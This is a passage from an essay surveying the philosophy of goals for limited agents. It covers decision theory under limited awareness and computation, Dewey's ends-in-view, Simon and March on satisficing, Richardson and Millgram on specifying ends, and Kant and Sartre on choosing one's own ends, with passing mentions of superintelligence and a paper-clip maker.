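Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences, was aware of this. He compared his approach to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach to the proverb about crossing a bridge when you come to it, as quoted in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an article by his son. Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds, which *Making decisions in large worlds* describes as worlds where it is always feasible to look before you leap.

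The economist Ken Binmore thinks later writers have forgotten this restriction. His *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else. Savage's axioms require a person's judgments to be consistent. He expected her to achieve this by considering every piece of information she might receive, asking what she would then believe, and revising her first reactions until they all fit together. Savage revised his own choices between some gambles in this way after the economist Maurice Allais showed him they were inconsistent. In a large world nobody can finish this process, because nobody can list all the possible discoveries. Binmore gives the example of Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light don't simply add.

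Binmore is mostly concerned with beliefs, but Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts. An act is defined by its outcome in each possible state of the world. An agent that can't list the states can't specify the acts, so the theorem doesn't give it a utility function either.

A limited agent can still have a definite goal. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) gives the example of a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She is deciding whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She is 90% confident that the moth will eat it, but never considers that the moth might become a pest itself by eating native plants. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did eradicate the cactus, though other imported species turned out much worse.

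The conservationist hasn't thought about a plague of moths, but her goal applies to it anyway. She wants to get rid of pests, and she will consider the plague bad as soon as someone mentions the possibility. A goal can be a general rule that covers outcomes nobody has imagined. Someone who wants as many people as possible to be alive in 2100 can rank two futures full of technologies she has never heard of, as long as she can count the people in them.

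The conservationist's goal may not specify how bad a plague of moths would be compared with the cactus. Suppose she comes to think that a moth that eats the cactus has an even chance of going on to attack native plants. If we ignore the resources she would waste if the moth failed, releasing it is worthwhile only if a plague of moths is less than twice as bad as the cactus. Wanting to get rid of weeds and pests doesn't determine whether it is. Steele and Stefánsson don't try to settle such questions, because they study how to reason with limited awareness of possibilities, and they take the agent's ends as given.

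Having a child is a harder case because it may change a person's idea of what there is to care about. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that some people can't decide rationally whether to become parents, because their decision depends on what it is like to have a child, and they can't know this until they have one. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that a future parent may be unaware of some possibilities. She might discover a kind of tiredness she had never imagined, one that still lets her function reasonably well, or find that she cares how sociable her child is. But they deny that this makes a rational choice impossible.

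They suggest adding one further possibility to her list, a "catch-all" for everything she hasn't thought of. To value it, she asks how someone exactly like her, but with greater awareness, would value it. If she is unsure, she takes an average:

*v*(*o*) = *P*(*v*₁) × *v*₁(*o*) + *P*(*v*₂) × *v*₂(*o*) + …

Here *v*(*o*) is the value she now puts on outcome *o*. Each of *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on is a way her more aware self might value outcomes, and *P* is how likely she thinks she is to come to value them that way.

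Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she would value the catch-all at 10, a 30% chance of 0 and a 20% chance of −20. Her current value for it should be 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 20 = 1. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and values parenthood at 6 in all the cases she can describe, then parenthood is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5. If staying childless is worth 4 whatever happens, she should have the child. She can get evidence for these guesses from people who are already parents, or from how surprises turned out in similar past decisions.

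This is a good reply to the claim that unforeseen outcomes make planning impossible, but the calculation assumes that her more aware self won't have changed in any other way that makes her less worth deferring to, and that her probabilities for the events won't change. Steele and Stefánsson accept that their principle may rarely apply. They also say in a note that it should strictly be weaker, requiring only that her current valuation be neither higher nor lower than her more aware one. That is compatible with her having no current valuation at all, which matters a great deal to whether she already has a complete ultimate goal.

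In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson defends the standard theory differently. She argues that becoming aware of new possibilities is an increase in a person's power to tell things apart, and that orthodox Bayesian theory already has room for this. Her argument concerns beliefs, but we can apply it to the laundry robot. Suppose the old model divided shirts into "wet", worth 0, and "not wet", worth 1, and the robot now divides "not wet" into dry and damp, which it considers equally likely. It would be natural to require the two new values to average 1, which narrows them down but doesn't fix them. Dry and damp could both be worth 1. Then X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.6, so the robot should prefer X. Or dry could be worth 1.4 and damp 0.6. Then Y is worth 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, and the robot should prefer Y.

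Limited awareness can therefore leave a goal undefined, as it may for the future parent, but it doesn't always. The person who wants to maximise the number of people alive has a defined goal and only lacks knowledge.

### Too much to calculate

Even an agent with a complete list of outcomes and a utility for each one would usually find the sums too long to compute. Suppose it has ten possible actions at each step, and each can lead to ten different observations. The first step can then go 100 ways, the first two 10,000, and the first twenty 10⁴⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of these twenty-step sequences every second would need more than 20,000 times the present age of the universe to finish.

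In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian concluded that perfectly rational agents do not exist except in trivial environments. A perfectly rational agent would choose the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, but choosing takes computation, which takes time. They considered two weaker standards. The first requires only that the agent eventually arrive at the right action, so a chess program could meet it even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose the right move. The second requires the agent to do the optimal amount of thinking before it acts, but working out how much to think also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

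Russell and Subramanian recommend evaluating programs instead of individual actions, using a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program that the machine can run would serve the goal better in that environment. Each machine can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one must be best.

They illustrate their results with an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simplified version, one letter arrives each second. A quick program takes one second per letter and sorts 90% correctly, while a careful program takes three seconds and sorts 99% correctly. In an hour, the quick program sorts 3,240 letters correctly and the careful program only 1,188, because two-thirds of the letters go past before it can read them. On a machine three times as fast, the careful program keeps up and sorts 3,564 correctly, so it is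 better. The goal on both machines is to sort as many letters correctly as possible, and that goal determines which program is better on each.

An agent's limits can even reverse which strategy serves its goal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If players without limits repeat the game a fixed number of times, the only stable outcome is that they always betray each other. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that, with the same payoffs, nearly full cooperation can be stable when the players are simple machines with limited memory.

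This is a convincing reply to the claim that limited computing power by itself makes a goal undefined. If we couldn't say what the agent was trying to achieve, we couldn't say which program was best for achieving it. Limited computing power instead prevents the agent from using the goal as a direct guide to action.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that *V* is defined, so it doesn't apply to the case of the damp shirts. If the goal doesn't rank the outcomes that two programs produce, neither program is better. Second, the standard may belong more to the designer than to the agent. Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does and leave open whether it thinks at all. The best program for a very small machine might be a list of fixed responses that doesn't represent the goal. The goal could explain why an engineer installed that program, but it would be odd to say that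 the machine itself wanted letters to reach the right address.

The best program is also hard to find. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct one for a simple class of machines. For harder cases they propose a weaker standard: a program is good enough if it would match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. An agent that tried to choose its own program would face the original difficulty again, because it would have to compare programs using its own limited computing power.

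### Effects in the distant future

The calculation becomes harder when an agent cares about all the consequences of its actions. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares the life of a pregnant woman. Centuries later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that saving or ending a life affects who will exist in every later generation, so the unforeseeable effects may be far larger than the foreseeable ones. Someone whose ultimate goal is to bring about the best consequences therefore seems to have almost no idea how to pursue it.

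The usual answer is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this for simple cases such as helping an old lady across the road. Helping her may delay other people and change which children they later conceive, and one of those children could be a tyrant. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a tyrant. The agent has no reason to think either outcome is more likely, so they can ignore both and consider only the effect on the lady.

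Greaves thinks this doesn't work when there are real reasons on both sides. Distributing bed nets against malaria saves children, which may change the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that this would be good in the long run and that it would be bad, and they don't cancel neatly. Suppose the nets save eight lives now, and reasonable estimates of the later effects range from 20 lives lost to 30 gained. The total then ranges from 12 lives lost to 38 gained, and the agent can't say whether distributing the nets is better than doing nothing.

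Her goal is still definite. If she wants to save as many lives as possible, and someone showed her two complete histories of the world, she could count the lives saved in each and choose the one with more. But she has no single reasonable set of probabilities for which history her action would lead to. More computing power might supply one, or the evidence might not support one. In either case, she can't use her goal to make this decision. A goal with nearer consequences, such as having enough nets for her own village this year, would avoid most of this problem.

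### The argument from open-endedness

A second LessWrong essay, by the same writer as the one about the yellow cheese, makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence capable of making new discoveries must have incoherent preferences. The essay is partly an attempt to give Yudkowsky the concrete example he had asked Thornley for.

The essay describes an artificial intelligence with three functions. The first turns raw input into internal variables, much as an image classifier turns a picture into the label "square" or "circle". The second builds a world model, a set of functions for estimating each variable from the others. The third treats combinations of inputs and functions as plans and ranks them from best to worst.

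The argument depends on a time lag. The second function can run only after the first has finished, and by then the world may have changed. So the third function has to rank plans without knowing exactly which inputs they will receive. A cook has a similar problem if she must rank recipes without knowing what is in the cupboard, since an omelette could be the best choice with fresh eggs and the worst with rotten ones. The author accepts that the lag hardly matters in ordinary situations, where recent data is a good guide, but it matters a great deal at the frontier of knowledge.

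The author's example is a scientist who searches for alien life. The search might lead to an invasion, to peaceful first contact, or to a Nobel Prize and nothing else. She ranks these outcomes very differently, so the search could be first, fourth or tenth on her list of preferences, and she has no information about which. The author argues that this is unlike a lottery because she has no probabilities to work with. On this view, averaging the possibilities would be arbitrary, and any further estimate of probabilities would come from another model with the same problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind define a system as open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The author argues that a superintelligence has to be open-ended and therefore has to pursue goals with unknown inputs, so it can't rank its preferences coherently.

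Several readers had trouble with the notation. One asked what the second function was for, because if all the variables have values, a function could read off the first value without estimating anything. He also objected that preferences should rank states of the world, whereas the third function seems to rank the data from which the agent estimates those states. The author replied that people can rank only symbolic representations of world states, not the states themselves.

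Even if this is right, the scientist in the example ranks her representations consistently, preferring peaceful contact to invasion throughout. She can't rank the search, an action that could lead to either. Similarly, nobody considers the owner of a lottery ticket inconsistent for not knowing where it will end up in her ranking, since it might win a fortune or nothing.

The author's remaining claim is that she has no probabilities. Decision theorists can represent this by giving her several sets of probabilities instead of one, an approach called imprecise probability. Suppose she values an invasion at −100, peaceful contact at 50, the prize alone at 10 and staying with her ordinary research at 0. One reasonable set of probabilities for the three results of the search is 5%, 15% and 80%, which makes the search worth −5 + 7.5 + 8 = 10.5. Another is 30%, 10% and 60%, which makes it worth −30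 + 5 + 6 = −19. If she prefers one option to another only when it is worth more under every set, she has no preference between the search and her ordinary research.

Her preferences are incomplete, but they don't conflict. If X is better than Y on every set of probabilities, and Y is better than Z on every set, then X is better than Z on every set, so her preferences can't form a cycle. She can still prefer one search to another. For example, she would prefer a telescope that made every result slightly better, however likely an invasion is. The essay is meant to show that her preferences are inconsistent, but it shows at most that they are incomplete in the way Thornley had already described.

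The author also suggests that the scientist values searching for its own sake, whatever the consequences. This weakens the case for incoherence, because a utility function that assigns 1 to searching and 0 to everything else would represent that preference. The author anticipates this objection and replies that the scientist's other actions might distinguish her from an agent with that function, but gives no example of such an action.

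Open-endedness doesn't require a special kind of goal either. A commenter on the earlier essay pointed out that exploration can be instrumental. A superintelligence with a fixed goal could investigate the unknown for the same reason the doctor would run her test. The author replies that a goal to create something new can't refer to the new thing directly, because it doesn't exist yet. A physicist looking for a theory of quantum gravity can only describe what the theory should do, but that description may be enough to tell a successful theory from a failure.

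Imprecise probabilities do not answer the author's further point that the range of possible results may be unknown, in which case the scientist can't write down even one set of probabilities. She is then in the same position as the future parent. She could add a catch-all for results she hasn't imagined and guess how she would value them. But if the signal came from something she could classify neither as alive nor as a machine, her wish to find alien life might not determine whether she had succeeded.

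## The view that ends are worked out while acting

Several philosophers and social scientists think a limited agent neither has nor needs a fixed ultimate goal, because it can work out what it wants as it acts. For example, the scientist whose signal comes from something neither alive nor a machine could look at what she has found and then decide whether it was the kind of thing she was hoping for. They think people do this all the time, and that it is perfectly rational.

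### Dewey's ends-in-view

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the classic statement of this view in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He thought that action comes before goals, and that other philosophers had the order wrong. In his example, people first threw and shot things without any purpose. They noticed that they liked some of the results, began to aim at those, and later made targets because targets made shooting more interesting. Dewey calls a goal of this kind an end-in-view, meaning a foreseen result that helps someone decide what to do now. When a sailor reaches the harbour he has steered for, his activity continues, but he needs to start doing something else.

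Totschnig attacks the common argument that an agent without a well-defined goal would do nothing or act arbitrarily. Dewey would deny that it would do nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people are normally active and need goals to direct their activity, not to start it. Young children, for example, move constantly even when they achieve nothing in particular by it.

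Dewey also thought that a wish isn't yet an aim. Many people must have wished for light without the trouble of oil lamps, but the wish was only a daydream until Edison studied how light occurs in nature and looked for ways to reproduce it. What people can aim at therefore depends on what they know how to do, so they gain new aims as they learn.

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that means and ends form a continuum, since every end someone reaches becomes a condition of what she does next. He borrowed Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners like the taste of the meat, and villagers start burning down houses whenever they want pork. Dewey thought the story was absurd only because we can't value an end separately from what must be given up to reach it. But a defender of fixed goals can easily reply that the villagers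 want houses as well as pork. The story shows that pursuing one goal and forgetting the others is foolish. Dewey makes this point himself when he compares a single all-important end to a finger held so close to the eye that it hides a mountain.

Dewey has a better reply to Aristotle, who assumed that an instrumental goal is worth pursuing only for the sake of what it serves. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of his 1916 book on education, Dewey says that pupils should at some time enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, as they might enjoy poetry, and that otherwise it will be less useful to them later as a means. If Dewey is right, arithmetic can be worth doing before anyone knows what it will be useful for.

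Ultimate and instrumental goals still differ on this view. A man who has a tooth drilled wants the drilling only as a means, because he would happily skip it if the pain went away without it. The pupil who enjoys arithmetic wants it for its own sake, so it is an ultimate goal by the usual definition. Dewey is arguing against the idea that people have a fixed and complete set of ultimate goals before they act.

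He also had a political reason to care where aims come from. In *Aims in Education*, he says that where social relations are unequal, some people take their aims from others instead of from their own experience, and the aims they think of as theirs then serve other people's purposes.

### Simon and March

The terms "bounded rationality" and "satisficing" come from the economist Herbert Simon, as Solving for Pattern's *Herbert Simon* (2013) notes. To satisfice is to set a threshold for what is good enough and take the first option that reaches it.

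Satisficing is compatible with a fixed goal. Suppose a tenant would score the flats in a city anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and she deducts 2 points for the time and trouble of each viewing. If the best flat she has found scores *r*, one more viewing will improve on it by (100 − *r*)²/200 on average. This equals the 2-point deduction when *r* is 80, so her best policy is to take the first flat that scores at least 80. If she learned that the scores only went up to 50, her threshold would fall to about 36. She is satisficing in both cases, with the same goal of getting the best flat she can after deducting points for the viewings.

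Simon went further in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, where he describes "designing without final goals" in a chapter on social planning. His own definition of design, as devising ways to turn existing situations into preferred ones, seems to require a preference to begin with. But he compares designing without final goals to painting in oils, where each patch of colour gives the painter new ideas about what to paint next, so her goals change as she works. Simon thought that what planners call final goals are criteria for choosing the conditions they will leave to their successors, who will have goals of their own.

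Simon's colleague James March applied the same idea to individual choice. In *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978), he describes a rational choice as a guess about future consequences and a guess about future preferences. The paper begins with a student who asked him whether decision theory might make people's decisions worse. March answered that theorems supported it and clients were willing to pay for it, but he thought the question was reasonable.

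The doctor's test of treatment B improves her first guess but not her second. March had already suggested a remedy in his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, which criticises three beliefs that modern society takes on faith: that purposes exist before choices, that people must be consistent, and that they should decide by calculating effects. He recommended that people sometimes treat their goals as hypotheses and suspend their usual rules for a while, to see what they come to like. *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness* (2005) describes this as a complement to the methods that improve the first guess.

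A decision theorist could reply that this is just another experiment. Someone who joins a pottery class on a whim may be finding out what she already likes, and she could then estimate the value of the class, like that of the doctor's test. March's proposal is more radical if the class changes her. She may come to love pottery because she has practiced it for a year, in which case she had no earlier preference for the class to reveal.

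### Hume's dilemma

The main objection to this view is what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Suppose the paper-clip maker revises its ultimate goal. If it does so for a reason, the paper-clip goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and that standard seems to have been its real ultimate goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Instrumental goals don't have this problem, since an agent can keep the ones that serve its further goals and discard the rest.

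Yet people do seem to learn better ultimate goals. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who comes to value warmth and good cheer above money. We think his basic values have changed and that he is better for it. We could say instead that he wanted happiness all along and has found a better way to get it, but Petersen agrees with Aristotle that we say very little when we name happiness as the goal.

Philosophers who defend specification of ends think the dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that someone can reason about an end by making it more definite. Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about the ends themselves. Aurel Kolnai contradicted this in the title of a 1962 article, "Deliberation Is of Ends". David Wiggins argued in 1975 that Aristotle's phrase covers two different relations. Booking a table contributes to a good evening by helping bring it about,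 while good conversation contributes by being part of it. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday often has to work out what would count as one before she can ask how to get it.

Henry Richardson developed the idea of specifying ends in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. Roughly, a specification adds relevant detail to an end, such as where, when or how to pursue it, and anything that satisfies the new end must also satisfy the old one.

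Suppose a student wants a good career. This end rules out jobs she would be ashamed of, but it doesn't settle whether she should go into surgery or epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread. She also wants to help sick people and to live near her parents. She first specifies her end as "a career as a surgeon". Then she learns that trainee surgeons have to move to a new city every two years. On a hospital placement, she finds the operations duller than she expected and spends her evenings trying to work out why one ward has so many infections. So she revises the specification to "a career finding out why patients fall ill, at a hospital in my own city". Any job that fits this description is still a good career, but her end is now specific enough for her to decide which courses to apply for.

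She has done more than find a means, because working as an epidemiologist is the good career, not something that will cause her to have one later. She also had reasons for changing her mind, since she took account of two facts and another of her ends.

### Coherence as the standard

Petersen thinks the student's second attempt is better than her first because it is more coherent. Her beliefs and ends support one another, and she treats all of them as open to revision. Beliefs can shape goals, since an agent can't coherently aim to make clips from a material it believes doesn't exist. Goals also shape beliefs, because they determine which of countless possible facts are worth finding out. Petersen thinks coherence avoids Hume's dilemma because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

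He mentions Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's argument that the best formal model of coherence is a problem of satisfying weighted constraints. The reasoner accepts or rejects each belief, action and end. She should accept both or reject both if two items support each other, and accept only one if they conflict. The most coherent set of choices satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight.

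Suppose the student gives a weight of 3 each to helping sick people and living near her parents. Surgery supports helping sick people with a weight of 3, and epidemiology supports it with a weight of 2. If she chooses epidemiology, she can keep both ends, for a total of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. If she chooses surgery and gives up living near her parents, the total is 3 + 3 = 6. Both plans respect the conflicts between surgery and epidemiology and between surgery and living near her parents, so the weights of those conflicts don't affect the comparison. Surgery would have had the higher total if living near her parents had a weight of less than 1.

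The student may have discovered her goal through this process, or she may have changed it. Suppose the hospital could have placed her on a surgical ward or with its infection team, and she would have come to love whichever work she did. Then nothing about her beforehand made epidemiology the right answer, and her experience settled what her end had left open. If she would have ended up in epidemiology after any reasonable series of placements, it is more natural to say she discovered what she wanted. Both cases seem fairly common, so specification can involve either discovering a goal or changing it.

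Defenders of fixed goals may say that she wanted a good career throughout and that this was her ultimate goal, which is a fair description under Richardson's condition. But this goal was too vague to rank surgery and epidemiology, so it wasn't the complete goal that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. Her later goal was more complete, but her experiences had helped to produce it.

Scrooge is harder to fit into this account. Good cheer isn't a more detailed version of getting rich, so by Richardson's condition it can't be a specification of his old end. We could call it a specification of happiness, but then almost any change of heart would count as specification. Petersen may be right that there is no sharp line between working out one's ultimate ends and finding means to a vaguer one, but there are still clear cases on each side, and Scrooge seems to have replaced one goal with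 another. This was rational only if coherence can justify dropping an end as well as specifying one.

This brings back the first half of Hume's dilemma. If Scrooge gives up an end for the sake of coherence, perhaps coherence was his ultimate goal. But a person could easily be coherent by wanting almost nothing. A man whose only end was to stare at a wall would have no conflicts to resolve, yet hardly anyone would take him as a model. Similarly, scientists try to avoid contradictions, but we don't conclude that consistency is their goal, because they could achieve it by believing very little. Coherence seems to be a similar constraint on how people pursue their other ends.

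Because coherence is only a limit, it still allows many different ends. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that it is highly controversial whether coherence alone is enough to make someone ethical. Someone who specifies her ends starts from the ones she has, and if they are terrible, coherence may only help her pursue them in a more organised way.

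The weights are also a problem. If the student's weights were fixed from the start, they already determined a ranking of every combination of her ends and plans, and a decision theorist could say that this ranking was her real goal. If they can change, we can ask what standard she uses to change them. Elijah Millgram, whom Petersen quotes, admits that coherence is a vague idea and expects it to need specification too. This is circular, though perhaps no worse than scientists revising their methods in light of results they got by using them. But when two revisions are equally coherent, the choice between them is arbitrary, as in the second half of Hume's dilemma, and defenders of specification have to accept that some reasonable people will end up with different ends for no deeper reason.

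### Learning what matters

People who reason by coherence can only use material they already have. Millgram thinks experience supplies more. In his 1997 book *Practical Induction*, he argued that people learn what matters from particular cases, much as they learn general facts by observation. The student's boredom during operations was evidence about surgery, even though her earlier plans hadn't taken boredom into account.

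In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) also rejects the usual picture of limited agents as imperfect versions of an ideal one. On the older understanding of satisficing, there is a correct answer, such as the option with the highest expected utility, and people use a shortcut because finding that answer would take too long. The tenant looking for a flat fits this description. Millgram prefers a newer understanding, on which there may be no correct answer for the shortcut to approximate, because hardly anyone's preferences meet the conditions for having a utility function.

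For Millgram, the mark of an agent is that it stays on track when things get in its way. If he kicks a ball towards his car, a gust of wind may blow it off course, but if he walks to the car, he will allow for the wind and go around any children in the way. An agent stays on track with its "mission", which needn't be a goal. A politician may serve his constituents for decades by repeatedly changing his goals, and even his principles. People often object that serving his constituents is then his goal. Millgram answers that a goal can be completed, whereas the politician can never finish serving his constituents. This isn't very convincing, since making as many paper clips as possible is a goal that can't be completed either. His better answer is that the politician keeps revising his idea of what serving people involves, so there is no stable description that he is trying to make true.

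Whether a fixed goal helps an agent depends on its surroundings. Millgram imagines a social climber in old-regime France who cares only about his standing among the nobility. When a revolution abolishes the nobility, he has nothing left to pursue. An agent that sticks to its plans will do well in an orderly society but badly in a failed state, where nobody can plan far ahead. A third kind of agent does more of whatever is going well and less of whatever is going badly, and picks new goals accordingly. It can carry on after the revolution, but it is vulnerable to drugs that make it feel that things are going well. An agent driven only by goals or plans wouldn't become addicted in this way.

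Learning from experience works best when people can try an option without much commitment. Laurie Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about choices that don't allow this, such as whether to have a child. Paul is most interested in experiences that teach someone what something is like and also change what she cares about. She imagines a person who could become a vampire. The person's friends who have done it all say that it is wonderful, but that no human could understand why.

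Changes in what someone cares about cause the most difficulty. Suppose a woman now values a childless life at 10 and parenthood at 4, but as a parent she would value parenthood at 12 and a childless life at 3. Whichever she chooses, she will be glad of it. Steele and Stefánsson's method doesn't settle which she should choose, because parenthood would change her values as well as her awareness.

Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to find out what the new life would be like and who she would become, which she can answer now. But curiosity can't be the only thing that counts, since very few people would go to prison just to learn what it is like. She has to want some discoveries more than others, and for that she needs other ends. Agnes Callard doubts that such changes usually happen all at once, and thinks people acquire new values gradually by working towards them.

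### Progress and drift

If people's ends keep changing, they need some way to tell whether the changes are improvements. Millgram's addict thinks his life is going well whenever he gets the drug, so his feelings about his new goal can't tell him whether it is an improvement. Dewey would have him look at all the consequences, including his lost job and his neglected children. This works as long as the addict still cares about his job and his children. In general, people can judge a change in one end by the ends they aren't currently revising.

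The method is less reliable over a long period. Suppose someone has ten ends and replaces one of them every year, always with something that fits better with the other nine. After ten years, none of the original ends is left. Each change looked like an improvement when she made it, but the person she was at the start might be appalled by the result. Frequent changes also lose her money, as circular preferences do in a money pump, if she keeps giving up things that she has paid for and will want again.

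Millgram uses the film *Zelig*, about a man who fits in wherever he goes, to raise a similar problem. In a hostile society the man would fit in out of fear, and on an early kibbutz out of enthusiasm for an ideal. If his reasons for fitting in change completely, it is hard to say why he still has the same mission. Millgram concludes that we have no clear idea what it would mean for an agent to stay on track through unlimited changes of this kind. He doesn't think this matters much for real people, who change less than Zelig, and he accepts that we can recognise particular cases where someone has stayed on track.

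We can sometimes do better than judging each step in a change of ends separately. We can ask whether the person can explain the whole change in terms her earlier self would also accept. Scrooge can point out that he was lonely and that nobody would mourn him, and the old Scrooge could have understood both facts. An addict may be able to say only that he now wants the drug. This test won't settle every case, because someone may no longer share enough with her earlier self to give such an explanation.

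The test for drift is much simpler for an agent with a fixed and complete ultimate goal, since any move away from that goal counts. But Scrooge's reform would then count as drift too, if his goal had been to get as rich as possible.

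## The view that freedom is choosing one's own goals

Scrooge and Millgram's addict both end up with new goals, but most people would say that Scrooge became freer and the addict less free. A natural explanation is that Scrooge chose his new goal, whereas the drug gave the addict his. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on AI, Wheeler similarly thinks that agents are fully autonomous only if they can form their own life plans and revise them as they learn. But he admits that it is hard to say what makes a life plan the agent's own. A goal might be someone's own because her reason endorses it, because she simply chose it, or because she can defend it to other people.

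### Kant on setting ends

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), writes that rational nature differs from everything else because it sets itself an end. An end is a goal someone has adopted, which is more than an urge she feels. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), he argues that nobody can force an end on anyone else. A guard can make a prisoner dig a trench, but the prisoner digs only to avoid punishment, and the guard can't make him adopt the trench as a goal. Kant thinks that having an end always involves making it one's end, which is a free act, so the idea of a forced end contradicts itself.

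Propaganda and addictive drugs seem to be counterexamples, since they can leave people wanting what somebody else wants them to want. Kant could reply that the drug only produces a craving, and that the addict adopts an end when he decides to act on it. This reply works better for an addict who hates his addiction than for someone who grew up with propaganda and believes it.

For Kant, the power to set ends distinguishes human beings from animals. He infers that people have a duty to develop their talents, so that they will be ready for whatever ends they later adopt. A student might learn statistics, for example, before she knows whether she will become an epidemiologist. Kant says that reason doesn't determine which talents people should develop or how far, and that differences in their circumstances make the choice of occupation largely arbitrary.

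Happiness is one end that people don't seem to choose. Kant says that everyone inevitably wants to be happy, so nobody can have a duty to pursue her own happiness, since a duty constrains people to do what they are reluctant to do. An inevitable end is hard to reconcile with his claim that people have only the ends they make their own. But Kant also leaves each person to decide what her happiness consists in, so wanting to be happy determines very little about which goals she pursues.

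### Why Kant's autonomy is not free choice

Someone can set herself ends without being autonomous in Kant's sense. A will is autonomous when it is a law to itself, and heteronomous when it gets its law from some object it wants. Kant gives the example of two people who refuse to lie. One refuses because lying would damage her reputation. Her rule depends on a further goal, so it gives her no reason to be honest when nobody will find out. The other would refuse even if lying brought her no disgrace, so her rule doesn't depend on anything else she wants.

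Kant's account of autonomy conflicts with the idea that freedom is choosing one's own goals. Suppose a woman decides at 30 to devote her life to collecting stamps. A rule like "I ought to go to the auction" applies to her only because she likes stamps. Kant would allow the hobby, but he would deny that following such rules makes her autonomous, however freely she took up collecting.

An autonomous will needs a law that doesn't depend on wanting any particular thing. Kant thinks such a law can require only universality, meaning that people should act only on maxims, or personal policies, that they could also will everyone to follow. For example, a man might borrow money by promising to repay it, knowing he won't. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, so his policy works only because others don't follow it. Kant also points out that the lender can't share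 the borrower's purpose. She agrees to the loan only because she believes he will repay it.

In the last chapter of the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that obeying this law is freedom. He describes the will as the kind of causality that rational beings have, and considers a will free if it can act independently of outside causes. He thinks causes always operate according to laws, so a will that followed no law would be absurd. If the law came from outside, the will wouldn't be free, so a free will must follow its own law. Inclinations count as outside influences for Kant because people find themselves with them, as the stamp collector finds herself liking stamps.

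The will can't repeal this law or choose another in its place. Similarly, when a mathematician works out a proof for herself, nobody imposes the conclusion on her, but she isn't free to reach a different one. Kant even says that the more duty alone can compel a man, and the less physical force can, the freer he is. His example is a man who won't give up a pleasure whatever the consequences for himself, but gives it up at once, though very reluctantly, when he sees that it would make him neglect his sick father.

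For Kant, duty also requires everyone to adopt two ends, her own perfection and the happiness of others. It doesn't require her to adopt the perfection of others, because a person's perfection consists in being able to set her own ends by her own idea of duty, and nobody can do this for her. Kant leaves partly open how much to do for others and how much of one's own happiness to sacrifice. He therefore gives people a wide choice of goals within limits they can't choose, so it is a misreading to cite him as showing that a thinking being could freely adopt any goal.

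### Sartre's student

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, removes the limits. His first example is a paper-knife. Its maker knew what it was for before making it, so its essence (what it is and what it is for) came before its existence. People who believe in a creator usually think of human beings in the same way. Sartre complains that eighteenth-century atheists gave up God but still believed in a shared human nature. He argues that if nobody designed human beings, they exist first and then define themselves by what they do.

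This doesn't follow from atheism alone. Evolution isn't deliberate, but it still gave people hunger, fear and a need for company. Sartre doesn't need atheism as a premise, though, since he says at the end of the lecture that God's existence would make no difference. His main point is that no fact about a person can settle what she should aim at until she decides what to make of it. If she hears a voice from heaven, she has to decide whether it is an angel's. If she can have children, she has to decide whether to have them, and refusing to decide is also a choice.

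During the war, one of Sartre's pupils came to him for advice. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate. He wanted to go to England, join the Free French and avenge his brother. But his mother lived only for him and would despair if he left. Staying would certainly help her, while if he left he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms, and achieve nothing.

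Sartre thinks nothing could give the student an answer. The Christian command to love one's neighbour doesn't settle whether he owes more to his mother or to the other fighters. His feelings don't settle it either, because he can show that he loves his mother enough to stay only by staying, so he can't use the strength of that love as his reason. He could ask a priest, but some priests supported the Resistance and others collaborated. He would know roughly what each would advise, so in choosing a priest he would already be choosing the advice. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, "that is to say, invent".

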